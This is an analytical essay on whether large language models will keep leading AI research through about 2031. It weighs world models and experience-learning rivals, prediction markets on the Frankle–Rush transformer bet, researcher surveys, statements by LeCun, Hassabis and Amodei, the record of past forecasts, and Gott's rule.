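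LeCun is right that no robot can be trusted with a household's chores, but that is a high standard, and world models don't meet it either. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to plan each movement of up to about 13 centimeters, which is far too slow for most housework. In simulation, Anthropic's language model beat most specialized robot controllers. The evidence suggests that robots need better predictions of physical events, but not that developers should stop using language models to control them.

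Language models and world models are also easy to combine. A language model could turn "clear the table" into a list of smaller goals, and a world model could work out the movements. People supplied the smaller goals for both V-JEPA 2 and Dreamer 4. Assran and colleagues suggest connecting V-JEPA 2 to a language model so that users can state goals in words.

### The companies betting on a successor

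AMI Labs has raised $1.03 billion. LeCun wants to work with companies in manufacturing, biomedicine and robotics, and eventually to build a "universal world model" as the basis of a general system, according to The News' *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. He gave no date for the first universal world model. The company isn't trying to build a better chatbot (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*), so it may not appear in the main rankings for years even if its work goes well.

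World Labs, founded by the computer vision researcher Fei-Fei Li, has also raised more than $1 billion. It builds models that generate three-dimensional scenes and already sells them to designers and game developers. In late 2026 it released a product called Atlas to developers, according to the newsletter *Jensen Huang's Nvidia legacy, Claude Fable 5.2 and Anthropic's IPO*. World Labs could make money from scene generation without competing with language models at other tasks.

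Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, the company most fully committed to learning from experience. Press reports in early 2026 put its first funding round at about $1 billion. By December, the company had not publicly shown a general system that could compete with language models.

These sums are huge for young companies but small for frontier AI. By Epoch AI's estimate, AMI's total funding would cover about six weeks of OpenAI's 2025 spending on computation for research and development. That is enough money to show that a method works, but not to scale it to the size of the largest language models.

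Outsiders may be underestimating these companies because they publish so little. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article, names AMI as an example. But start-ups that need to raise billions more have good reason to show off a spectacular result, so their silence is weak evidence that they don't have one yet.

### What either approach would need to take the lead

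To take the lead, a world model would have to plan over much longer periods. Moving a cup takes a person perhaps five seconds, while the best language models had a 50% time horizon of about 16 hours on METR's software-heavy tasks in the spring of 2026. That is about 11,500 times as long, or 13.5 doublings. If world models improved as fast as language models, doubling their horizon every four months, they would need four and a half years to reach that level, and language models would have improved further by then. The tasks are too different for this to be a forecast, but it shows that matching language models' rate of improvement wouldn't be enough.

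A world model would also need knowledge that is hard to get from watching things happen. A video of someone at a desk contains very little information about contract law or the program on the screen. The obvious solution is to train the model on text as well, but if it depended on that text for its general abilities, it would count as a language model under the definition used here.

An agent that learns from experience could start with the knowledge in a pretrained language model. This makes it more likely than a pure world model to lead by 2031, but it would be building on language models, not replacing them. To replace them, it would have to acquire that knowledge through its own actions, and no system demonstrated so far comes close to doing this.

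A breakthrough could make these comparisons irrelevant. Language models went from almost zero to near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 in six months, so a low starting point doesn't rule out rapid progress. But OpenAI had already spent years building the models, software and data centers behind that result. A start-up would have to make the discovery and then get the computing power to use it.

### Would the large laboratories get there first?

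Large language models would probably stay in the lead, because they already use some of these methods. Gemini overtook AlphaProof partly by using AlphaProof's method, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, also created Genie 3 and Dreamer 4.

Language-model companies could use parts of world models. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2's encoder to a language model and got the best results for a model of that size on several video-understanding tests. A laboratory could also let its language models practice in generated worlds, as Dreamer 4 did. This would improve robots and other agents without replacing the language model that controls them.

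Continuous learning would be harder to adopt, because a developer would have to keep checking that a constantly changing model was still safe. A small company with few customers can take that risk more easily. But it would still have to keep its lead while larger competitors studied its work, and they would need only one convincing demonstration to know where to direct their computing power.

The large laboratories would have the most trouble if Sutton is right that starting from human knowledge holds a system back. They could not add the new method to their existing models, and would have to give up the pretraining they have spent billions on. AlphaGo Zero shows that human knowledge can hold a system back in a game with fixed rules and a clear winner, but nobody has shown the same in broader work.

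## What do researchers, forecasters and bettors expect now?

Forecasters mostly expect transformers to lead at the start of 2027, and the few people betting on the end of 2027 also lean toward transformers. AI researchers doubt that scaling will lead to AGI, but that is a separate question from whether LLMs will stay at the leading edge. No expert panel or large survey in 2026 seems to have covered which kind of system will lead over the next few years, so the evidence comes from small markets, one older survey and a few prominent people with companies to promote.

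### The Frankle–Rush wager

The best-known bet on the architecture claim ends on January 1, 2027. Jonathan Frankle bet that a "Transformer-like model" would still be the best at most language benchmarks on that day, according to the copy of the terms on Manifold. Sasha Rush bet that it would not. When Rush discussed the bet in a 2022 episode of the CS224U podcast, Frankle was a professor at Harvard, and Rush worked at Cornell Tech and Hugging Face, a company best known for its library of transformer models.

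Rush took his side partly because he was impressed by S4, an early state-space model from a university laboratory with a fairly small budget. He had also prepared a talk on how transformers had evolved in their first five years, and concluded that nothing important about their core design had changed. He hoped this wouldn't still be true five years later. He also thought it would be "a real coincidence" if the design that runs fastest on existing chips were also the smartest one.

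Even so, Rush already expected to lose. A company training a very large model has to plan years ahead, so he guessed that it would avoid major design changes even if a better design existed. Chip makers would then build their products around the transformer, making alternatives even harder to test. The interviewer, Chris Potts, suggested that Rush might still win if training became cheap enough for many more people to experiment. At the frontier, training has instead become more expensive, as runs have grown far larger.

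A few weeks before the deadline, Frankle looks almost certain to win the bet on any ordinary reading of its terms. No developer of a top model has announced that it has moved away from the transformer, and the strongest open-weight models all still use some form of attention. Neither man appears to have publicly conceded or claimed victory this year.

Rush's best remaining argument is over what counts as "Transformer-like". If OpenAI or Anthropic revealed that its best model used attention in only a quarter of its layers, the two men would have to decide whether it qualified. Rush said he would also need to discuss diffusion with Frankle. The terms may be loose because the bet was casual; the abstract of *Do we need Attention?*, a 2023 talk inspired by the wager, calls it "off-hand".

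### Why the odds are so far apart

In May 2024, will_aldred and elifland asked forecasters on the website Metaculus about almost the same proposition, in *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024). That October, 13 forecasters gave it a 72% chance. The forecast had risen to 90% by some point between February and September 2025, with 16 forecasters, and reached 98% that autumn, with 19.

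Manifold's market on the wager stood at only 56% in August 2025, so two groups considering nearly the same question in the second half of 2025 differed by about 40 points. By April 2026, the market had risen to 64%.

They probably didn't disagree that much about AI. The Manifold market copies the wager, including its vague terms, and one trader complained that the linked page contains no details. Another asked Rush about mixture-of-experts models and reported that they count as long as the experts are transformers, but nobody got an equally clear answer about hybrids.

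Uncertainty about whether hybrids count as transformer-like can produce the whole gap. Suppose a forecaster thinks the best model has a 50% chance of being an ordinary transformer, a 48% chance of being a hybrid, and a 2% chance of being something else. If the judges are certain to count hybrids as transformer-like, the forecaster should answer 98%. If there is only a 30% chance that they will, the answer becomes 50% + 0.3 × 48%, or about 64%. These percentages are invented to fit, but they show that one opinion about the technology can lead to both numbers.

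Thin trading probably matters too. Between August 2025 and April 2026, the Manifold market grew from 126 traders to 129, and the total traded rose from about 23,000 to 25,000 units of play money, so most of the people who set the price had made up their minds long before. One of the few who did trade sold a bet against transformers because they now expected researchers to work on reinforcement learning instead of looking for new architectures.

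A trader who was sure of Frankle's victory in April could have bought at 64 and received 100 in January, a return of 56% in under nine months. If many people had been paying attention and trusted the rules, buyers should have pushed the price up until that return disappeared. Metaculus avoids this problem because its forecasters don't have to tie up money, but it also had few participants, with only 19 forecasters.

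A similar market with clearer rules helps separate these explanations. Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* counted any model "still recognizable as a transformer with modifications". A no required a new architecture at least as different from transformers as transformers were from the recurrent networks before them, and the rules favored the transformer in close calls. In December 2025, a few weeks before the deadline, traders put the chance of yes at 97%.

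Clear rules seem to raise the price, but vague terms explain only part of the gap. In December 2024, with a year to go, Manifold had the market with clear rules at 68%, close to the wager market's 64% with less than nine months left. Manifold's traders seem to have been cautious about transformers when the deadline was far away, even under rules that favored transformers, so some of the gap should close as January approaches. Metaculus's figure seems closer to the truth, with most of the remaining doubt about how the two men will interpret their own terms.

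### Bets on later dates

Markets on later dates are even smaller, and the differences in their rules matter more than their prices. Manifold's *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?* was at 16% in February 2026 and 15% in April, and only six people had traded in it. It covers computer vision and time-series forecasting as well as language. A hybrid with transformer parts doesn't count as a loss for transformers, so the market would still resolve to no if every laboratory copied Kimi K3.

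In October 2025, Manifold traders put the chance at 63% that the best public multimodal model at the end of 2027 will have a transformer-like design. The price in another market implies about an 85% chance that transformers will stay dominant through 2027. These estimates could both be right, since a design can be dominant without being the best. But one market had ten traders and the other had six, so the difference may not mean anything.

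Manifold's *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture* has nearly the opposite rule for hybrids. A "significant fusion" of a transformer with other components can count as a new architecture, and so can a diffusion model. The new model must also be much better than earlier language models in some important respect and about as good at most tasks. The price in May 2026 was 28%.

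The traders disagreed about whether this had already happened. An automated trader put the chance at 75%, arguing that Mamba-3, a state-space model published in March, met all three conditions. Another trader told it to recheck the criteria. The second trader seems to be right, because matching transformers on standard benchmarks at a small scale does not mean matching the leading models at most tasks.

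Kimi K3, released in July, is a much better candidate. It scored about 5 points below the record at the time on Epoch AI's index. If the market's creator decides that this is close enough and that K3's memory savings matter enough, the market could resolve in favor of a new architecture at almost the same time as Frankle wins his bet.

Manifold's market on whether the first AGI will be a transformer, mentioned earlier, fell from 51% on February 1, 2026 to 44% three weeks later. Its rules count linear attention as attention, so Kimi K3 would pass the more-than-half test after all, although it would fail if only full attention counted. Nemotron 3 Ultra, another hybrid with similar aims and savings, would still fail because it relies mostly on state-space layers.

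None of these markets measures the chance that LLMs will stay at the leading edge, so the prices of 44% and 63% are not estimates of it. In some of the markets, a diffusion model trained on text would count against the transformer, even though it would still be a language model.

### The AAAI survey

The most widely quoted survey of researchers appeared in a March 2025 report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. The survey had 475 respondents, 67% of them academics. When asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, 76% said it was unlikely or very unlikely.

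The survey question doesn't mention a rival or a date, so the answers don't predict that language models are about to be overtaken, though they are often read that way. A researcher who thinks that AGI needs an idea nobody will have until 2040, and that language models will remain the best systems until then, would answer "very unlikely" and still expect language models to lead for the next five years. So would someone who thinks that AGI is impossible. Only respondents who expect the missing idea to arrive soon, and to work without a language model, have any reason to bet against LLMs before 2031. The survey doesn't show how many respondents expect this.

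The answers are more relevant to the scaling claim, but they don't settle it either, because scaling could produce most of the progress until 2031 and still fall short of AGI. It is also unclear what respondents meant by "current approaches". In early 2025, some may have been thinking of larger pretraining runs, while others would have included the new reasoning models.

The result also depends on who was asked. Steven Byrnes guesses, without polling anyone, that more than 95% of people in AI safety and governance expect language models to lead to superintelligence, in sharp contrast with the 76% of AAAI respondents. Academics can't afford to train frontier models, which gives them a reason to hope that something cheaper will matter more. People who work on AI safety may have chosen the field because they expect existing methods to succeed. The survey is also almost two years old, and its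 respondents had not seen the results of 2026.

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive don't show whether experts expect language models to stay in the lead. An expert who gives a date of 2035 may expect a scaled-up language model, a world model or something nobody has thought of. A more useful question, which experts could answer even if they disagreed about AGI, would be whether the highest-scoring system on a particular index, on a set date within the next five years, will have learned mainly from text.

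### LeCun's deadlines

LeCun is one of the few critics who have given dates. At the World Economic Forum in January 2025, he predicted that within three to five years nobody sensible would use language models as the central component of an AI system. That puts the deadline between January 2028 and January 2030, within the forecast period. He later said five years, which moves the deadline to 2030 or later.

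In mid-2026, LeCun made a different prediction with a much earlier date. According to the Taiwanese news site 鉅亨網's *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM*, he said the need for a paradigm shift would be obvious to everyone by early 2027, though this didn't mean there would be a solution by then. The original source seems to be a podcast interview, *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm*, whose summary gives the same date for the industry recognizing the shift.

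This newer prediction is much weaker than the one from 2025 because it is about what people will believe, and language models could keep leading for years after everyone had agreed that they needed replacing. It is also hard to judge. If "everyone" means academics, most of them already had doubts in March 2025. If it includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the prediction will almost certainly fail, since all three spent 2026 building larger language models that achieved record scores.

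LeCun has not promised quick results. At the VivaTech conference on June 17, 2026, he said that new paradigms were required but added, "It's not going to happen next year", according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). He also allowed that building better language models could be one path, though "kind of a slow way". On October 12, he told an audience in Seoul that AI's next breakthrough would come from systems that understand and predict the physical world, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). The report gives no date for that breakthrough.

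LeCun's plan for a successor to language models gives them a larger role than his slogans suggest. As 鉅亨網 describes it, some components would plan actions in the physical world, while a language model would handle communication and still do programming, mathematics and paperwork by itself. Most tests that rank general AI systems consist of that kind of work. If someone built his system in 2029, its scores on those tests might come almost entirely from its language model, while the world model did things that the tests barely measure.

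Under the rule adopted earlier, the whole system might not count as a language model. But a user who asked it to fix a program would be relying on one, and LeCun apparently doesn't object to that.

### Hassabis and Amodei

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also thinks existing models are missing something, but he expects to add it to them. According to a Manifold trader's summary of an interview, he said AGI probably needs one or two more breakthroughs, such as continual learning or better memory. He rejected the idea that large models are "a dead end" and called them a key component of the final system. This account is second-hand, but it fits DeepMind's work on both Gemini and world models.

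If Hassabis is right, the claim about language models is fairly likely to hold. The claim about scaling is less likely to, because a breakthrough in continual learning in 2028 could easily account for most of the progress between then and 2031. He would probably also have answered "unlikely" to the AAAI's question, which is another reason not to read that answer as a rejection of language models.

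Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has been the most optimistic of the three about existing methods. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* described powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", the phrase LeCun was mocking at VivaTech when he said that no such thing would exist next year. Amodei wrote that AI this powerful could arrive as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. He expected it to resemble existing language models in form, but said its architecture and training might be different.

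Amodei's earliest date, 2026, has now almost passed. In January 2026, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that such AI might be one or two years away, which moved the earliest date to 2027. He had offered 2026 only as a possibility, so he wasn't wrong, but his forecast has moved later, as LeCun's has.

Amodei and LeCun each have a large financial stake in being right. Their predicted dates conflict less than their speeches suggest, because Amodei could be wrong about how soon AI will match a country of geniuses and still be selling the world's best AI system in 2030. For LeCun's original prediction to come true, a different kind of system must have taken over the central role by 2030, and he doesn't expect that shift to start in 2027.

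## How well did earlier predictions about the leading approach do?

Most earlier predictions missed the rise of language models, and forecasters then underestimated how quickly the models would improve. Since 2022, some forecasts of progress have been too optimistic and others too pessimistic. Before language models, each leading approach in AI research stayed in the lead for about 4 to 12 years. Based on that history alone, a leading approach would have a 57–74% chance of staying in the lead for another five years, depending on how one counts.

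It should be easier to predict how fast the leading approach will improve than to predict which approach will lead, because test scores often follow a trend, while a change of leader usually starts with a breakthrough. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, notes that nobody can predict individual breakthroughs, but that progress over longer periods has been very steady in fields such as computer hardware, genomics and solar energy.

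### When games looked like the main road

From about 2016 to 2019, many researchers expected work on games to lead to general AI. Games offer fast practice and a clear winner. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European Go champion in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, five months later. In early 2019, DeepMind announced victories over professional StarCraft II players, and an OpenAI system beat the world champions at Dota 2. Christiano's 2016 guess that powerful AI would learn by reinforcement learning was consistent with what many researchers expected then.

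*We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next* (Hao, 2019) counted words in the abstracts of AI papers up to November 2018 and found that mentions of reinforcement learning were rising fast. It did not list language models among the main trends, although OpenAI had released the first GPT five months before the data ended and would release GPT-2 three weeks after the article was published.

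Paper counts are slow to show a change in the leading approach because they reflect what researchers are already working on. In *Implications for AI Research*, Senator (2026) counted papers with "large language model" or "LLM" in the title at AAAI's annual conference and found one in 2022, two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. The count jumped in 2024, almost four years after GPT-3 came out.

People who expected AI to advance through games were wrong about what would come first, but reinforcement learning did return. Carlini sees little fundamental difference between training DeepSeek's R1 on its own correct answers and having AlphaZero play Go against itself. In 2017, researchers lacked a model pretrained on text from which to start reinforcement learning.

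Hao's article also contains a prediction that has not come true so far. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told her that every decade had its own dominant technique and that the 2020s should be no different, so the era of deep learning might soon end. With three years of the decade left, deep learning, which includes language models, is still the dominant technique.

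### LeCun's cake

At a conference in December 2016, LeCun compared intelligence to a cake. Most of the cake was unsupervised or predictive learning (he later renamed it self-supervised learning), in which a system predicts one part of its input from the rest. Learning from labeled examples was the icing, and reinforcement learning was the cherry on top. He based the comparison on how much feedback each method provides. A reward gives the system a few bits of information once in a while, whereas predicting the next frames of a video could give it millions of bits per example.

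LeCun's prediction was excellent about method. Pretraining on text is self-supervised learning, and developers later added supervised learning (the icing in his analogy) and then reinforcement learning (the cherry). But his main example was video, and the method took off with text. Reinforcement learning has also become a much larger part of training since then.

LeCun was right about the method when most of the excitement in AI was about games, but he later made some of the worst known predictions about the systems that used it, so being right once about AI's direction evidently doesn't make a person's next prediction reliable.

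### Sutton and Gwern on computing power

Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) favored general methods over building in human knowledge because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers tend to plan as if they will always have the same amount of computation, so they improve their systems by building in human knowledge. But far more computation becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical project, and general methods then overtake those systems. The argument was controversial from the start, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a reply, *A Better Lesson* (2019), within a week.

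Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" has held up well, but it doesn't indicate which general method will lead. In 2019 it supported game-playing agents at least as strongly as language models.

Gwern made a more specific prediction in a May 2020 essay on the "scaling hypothesis", just after OpenAI described GPT-3. He argued that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can get more sophisticated behavior without designing it, by training ever larger networks on ever more data. His was the most successful of the well-known predictions, because he identified both the approach and the source of progress two and a half years before ChatGPT. The simplest version of the hypothesis held until about 2024, when reasoning training began to improve models more than larger pretraining runs did.

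### Two limits that models soon passed

In March 2022, Marcus argued in "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" that scaling laws were only observations that might stop holding, and that larger models were not getting better at what mattered most, such as truthfulness. Less than four months later, Google announced Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, which raised the record on MATH, a set of competition problems, from about 7% to 50%. ChatGPT followed in November and GPT-4 the next March.

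The title of Marcus's essay was wrong as a prediction about the next few years, and anyone who used the essay in 2022 to decide which approach to back would have chosen the wrong one. His complaints about reliability have held up much better.

LeCun made a more precise claim in a podcast interview in January 2022. He said that a model trained only on text, however powerful, would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object sitting on it, because this is so obvious that no text explains it. Within about a year, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which had learned from text and code, could answer questions about such situations.

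LeCun chose the table example because he thought language models could not get it right. He wrongly assumed that a model can learn a fact only if somebody has written it down. Text contains many indirect traces of how objects behave, and a model that has to predict text learns some of the regularities behind them. A skeptic can still reply that describing the result in words is not the same as understanding tables, and that may be true.

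### Carlini's mistake

Carlini went back over the talks he gave between about 2018 and 2021 and concluded that he had been "clearly and obviously wrong". He had treated language models as toys for research, perhaps useful for translation or for judging whether a review was positive. GPT-2 and GPT-3 didn't change his mind, and neither did PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model of 2022, which could explain jokes.

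He made this prediction because he thought that training a model to predict the next token would never produce coherent answers longer than a few paragraphs, and that such a model could not form an internal picture of the world. These were sensible guesses from an expert who worked with the models, so the mistake is more worrying than a careless one would be.

Carlini now recommends that skeptics name a limit in advance and agree to change their minds if a model passes it. In March 2025 he suggested some possible limits, such as that a language model could never learn a new board game just from reading the rules. Eighteen months later, GPT-6 Astra learned the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 without any rules to read. Carlini still expects something to stop language models from improving exponentially, but admits he has no idea what.

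### What language researchers believed in 2022

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) is the best record of what specialists thought just before ChatGPT. The survey, run in May and June 2022, asked people who work on natural language processing (NLP) whether they agreed with a series of statements and how many of their colleagues they thought would agree. Of the 480 people who finished it, 327 had written at least two papers for the field's main publications in the previous three years. The published results cover only those 327, about 5% of everyone who met that criterion.

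| Statement | Agreed | When it can be judged |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | Possibly not until 2100 |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | Never, because it is a value judgment |
| At least one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 will clearly draw on recent linguistics or cognitive science | 61% | 2030 |
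| NLP funding and jobs will fall by at least half from their peak within 10 years | 30% | 2032 |
| The same will happen within 30 years | 62% | 2052 |
| Industry is more likely than universities to produce the most-cited papers of the next 10 years | 82% | 2032 |

The respondents had guessed that 47% of their colleagues would agree with the first statement, so they overestimated support for scaling by 30 points, the largest error in the survey. They also guessed that only 58% would say the field focused too much on scale.

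The statement behind the 17% figure covers *any* important problem and allows for all the computation that could exist this century, but only for techniques established by 2022. Someone could reject it and still expect scaled-up language models to lead for decades, so the figure doesn't show that 83% of specialists failed to see ChatGPT coming. None of the statements was directly about which approach would lead.

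Other answers look more like failed predictions. Half of the respondents thought some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, and 51% thought some would require strong assumptions designed by experts. Developers of language models have since made enormous progress with very little of either. But both views were only about "some important problems", so they could still be right if a few such problems remain unsolved.

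The statement about 2030 looks doubtful. It surprised even Michael and colleagues, who noted that the most-cited systems of 2022 didn't seem to meet the condition either. The 10-year "winter" is still possible, but spending has risen sharply instead. It could happen even if language models flourish, because NLP might disappear as a separate discipline and its funding could collapse, as some respondents pointed out.

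The sample was clearly skewed. About 73% of respondents worked in universities, and 58% were in the United States, compared with 35% of members of the field's main association. Many found the survey through Twitter. Answers to at least one related question differed greatly by sector, with 82% of academics but only 58% of industry researchers saying that private companies had too much influence. The people building GPT-4 at the time would probably have answered the survey very differently.

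### Forecasts that were too low

Test scores make it easier to check predictions about the speed of progress. In August 2021, the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt started a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best scores on four tests, including MATH, where the record was then 6.9%. The paper that introduced MATH had reported that scores rose only slowly as models got larger, and that real progress would probably need better algorithms.

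The forecasters predicted a score of 12.7% on the MATH benchmark for June 2022, but the result was 50.3%, as Steinhardt (2022) reports in *AI forecasting one year in*. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, they predicted 57.1% and the result was about 68%. The forecasters had considered scores this high very unlikely on both benchmarks.

Google announced Minerva on the day the forecasts came due. If it had waited one more day, the MATH forecast would have looked far better. But Steinhardt had separately paid a respected group of forecasters about $2,500 to predict the score for 2026, and even they saw only about a one-in-four chance that it would be higher than 50.3%. By the start of 2025, the record was 94.8%, according to the Metaculus question page for *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021).

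The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts in AI or other fields, and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record on general questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities they gave to what then happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
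| The score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the mathematics olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four wrong forecasts reflect only one or two mistakes. All the outcomes depended on language models improving quickly, so a forecaster who didn't expect that would have gotten every row wrong.

The olympiad also shows that a forecast can be right about when a result will come but wrong about which approach will produce it. In 2022, someone could have correctly predicted a gold medal by 2025 but expected a specialized theorem prover to win it. A win by a specialized system would have looked even more likely in 2024, when AlphaProof came within one point of gold. In 2025, a general language model reached the gold-medal standard.

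Forecasters have made the same kind of error more recently. In late 2025, the institute's panel of experts gave a median forecast of 14% for the best 2026 score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, and didn't expect 33% until the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. But the problem set is small and changes over time. One reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved 5 problems out of 15, while earlier models had solved 3 between them. Each problem is worth almost 7 points, so the panel's error is smaller than it sounds.

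### Forecasts that were too high

After being surprised in 2022, some forecasters overcorrected. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* shows a community median of 76.3% for June 2023. The result was 69.6%, which was below even the lower end of the community's middle range and slightly below the median of the forecast Steinhardt published in July 2022. In *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), he reviewed his reasoning and found that he had identified most of the sources of improvement but had forgotten that larger models also train on more data.

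In the first contest, too, progress on one test was slower than forecasters expected. They had predicted that models would correctly classify 70.4% of images altered to fool the models.

A survey of 421 people about progress in 2025 had the most balanced results. Most of them followed AI closely and expected it to advance quickly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes:

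| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

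Even this enthusiastic group expected only about half the revenue that the companies achieved. It also expected far more public concern.

Longer-range forecasts have often been much too optimistic. Carlini quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who predicted in the 1970s that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues repeated an earlier survey of AI researchers. In 2022, respondents gave AI a 50% chance of beating people at every task by 2060, and in 2023 that date moved to 2047. Yet the forecast dates for 15 of the 18 specific milestones that researchers had first considered in 2016 had moved later.

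Respondents don't seem to have a settled view, since their answers changed with the wording of the question. When the researchers asked about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, the predicted date moved from 2047 to 2116. Asking for a probability instead of a year doubled the expected wait.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the Metaculus community and Steinhardt did best in Steinhardt's experiment, and that the contest's professional forecasters underestimated progress the most. Steinhardt thinks AI experts forecast better when they have to write down numbers and stand to gain from being right. He had previously judged them mostly by what they said in hallways.

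In the 2022 tournament, though, individual forecasters did no better across all subjects than a formula that extended the existing trend, or one that assumed nothing would change. Many questions were about things that rarely happen or change slowly, which helped the formulas. For the question of which AI approach will lead, assuming no change means predicting that the current leader will stay ahead.

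### How long did earlier approaches lead?

Any answer depends on where one puts the start and end dates, but rough dates are good enough here:

| Approach | In the lead | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Expert systems | 1980–1988 | 8 |
| Kernel methods | 2000–2012 | 12 |
| Convolutional networks | 2012–2020 | 8 |
| Game-playing reinforcement learning | 2016–2020 | 4 |

Expert systems applied rules that programmers had collected from human specialists to tasks such as diagnosing infections or configuring computers. Senator puts investment in them at about $1 billion in 1985 alone. Companies then found that the systems failed outside their narrow subjects, could not learn, and cost too much to maintain. By the end of the decade, researchers had moved on and stopped mentioning expert systems in their paper titles at the main AAAI conference. Businesses kept using them for years, and papers about deployed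 systems appeared at the conference's applied counterpart until at least 1996.

Funding for expert systems collapsed before any other general method beat them, and their successors took years to emerge. Many expert-system techniques survived as features of ordinary software such as databases.

Kernel methods, the best known of which is the support vector machine, classify a new example by measuring its similarity to training examples. They lost the lead in 2012, when Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by more than 10 percentage points. The group used a convolutional network, which slides the same small pattern detectors across the whole image. Around 2020, transformers began to match convolutional networks on images too. Game-playing systems continued to play well but lost the lead because language models were useful for so much else.

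The table leaves out most of the 1990s, when several methods competed and none clearly led. Hao assigns that decade to Bayesian networks, but she assigns one technique to each decade, which seems too simple.

The four approaches led for 32 years in total, and language models add about six more if their lead began with GPT-3 in 2020. Four leads ended in those 38 years, so the chance that a lead ends in any given year is roughly 1 in 9.5. At that rate, the chance that language models keep the lead for another three years is (1 − 1/9.5)³, or about 72%, and the chance that they keep it for another five is about 57%.

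Convolutional networks, AlphaGo and language models all use deep learning, and counting them as one approach changes the estimate a lot. Deep learning has now led for 14 straight years. On this count, the leading approach has been replaced only twice in 34 years, and the chance that the current one keeps its lead rises to 83% over three years and 74% over five. The finer grouping is closer to the question about language models, but it also counts changes that a company could make today without giving up language models. For example, replacing convolutional networks with transformers was a change of architecture, and a similar change now would count against only the claim about architecture.

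Four cases are also a very small sample, and conditions have changed. In 2012, a university group with two graphics cards could take the lead. Senator also notes that in the 1980s small companies built special machines for expert systems and soon lost to cheaper general-purpose computers, whereas the chips for language models come from some of the richest companies in the world.

### Gott's rule

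The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a way to estimate how long something will last from its age alone. It leads to the same formula that Astral Codex Ten called Lindy's Law. If something will exist for a total time T and you look at it at a random moment, its age t is a fraction f of T, and f is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1.

It will last at least Δ longer if T is at least t + Δ. Since T = t/f, this is the same as saying that f is no larger than t/(t + Δ). And because every value of f is equally likely, the probability is

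t/(t + Δ)

Gott's favorite example was the Berlin Wall, which he visited in 1969, when it was eight years old. Under the rule, the wall had an 8/32, or 25%, chance of standing for another 24 years, and it fell 20 years after his visit.

For language models, the answer depends on when their lead began:

| Starting point | Age in years | Lasts 3 more | Lasts 5 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning wins ImageNet (2012) | 14 | 82% | 74% |
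| The transformer (2017) | 9 | 75% | 64% |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 6 | 67% | 55% |
| ChatGPT (2022) | 4 | 57% | 44% |

The spread is the first reason to treat the rule as weak evidence. People can get a high number by starting with ImageNet or a low one by starting with ChatGPT, and the rule gives no way to decide which starting point is right.

The assumption that we are asking at a random moment is also doubtful. Gott had visited Berlin for unrelated reasons, but people ask how long language models will lead because the models are at the height of their fame. Interest in that question might be strongest shortly before a decline, or early in a very long run.

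Most importantly, the rule is based only on age. It would produce the same estimate if a rival had just matched GPT-6 Astra on every test, or if every other research program had closed down. Direct evidence about rivals, funding and the rate of improvement should count for much more when it is available. The rule is still a useful check on overconfidence. Anyone who gives language models a 95% chance of leading for another five years should be able to say which facts justify a figure so far above those in the table.

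### The predictions people remember

The famous predictions are a biased sample. People quote predictions that were very wrong, like Minsky's, or very right, like Gwern's, and have forgotten thousands of dull or vague ones. If 1,000 commentators each answered five yes-or-no questions about AI by tossing a coin, about 31 would get all five right, and some of them would now have large audiences.

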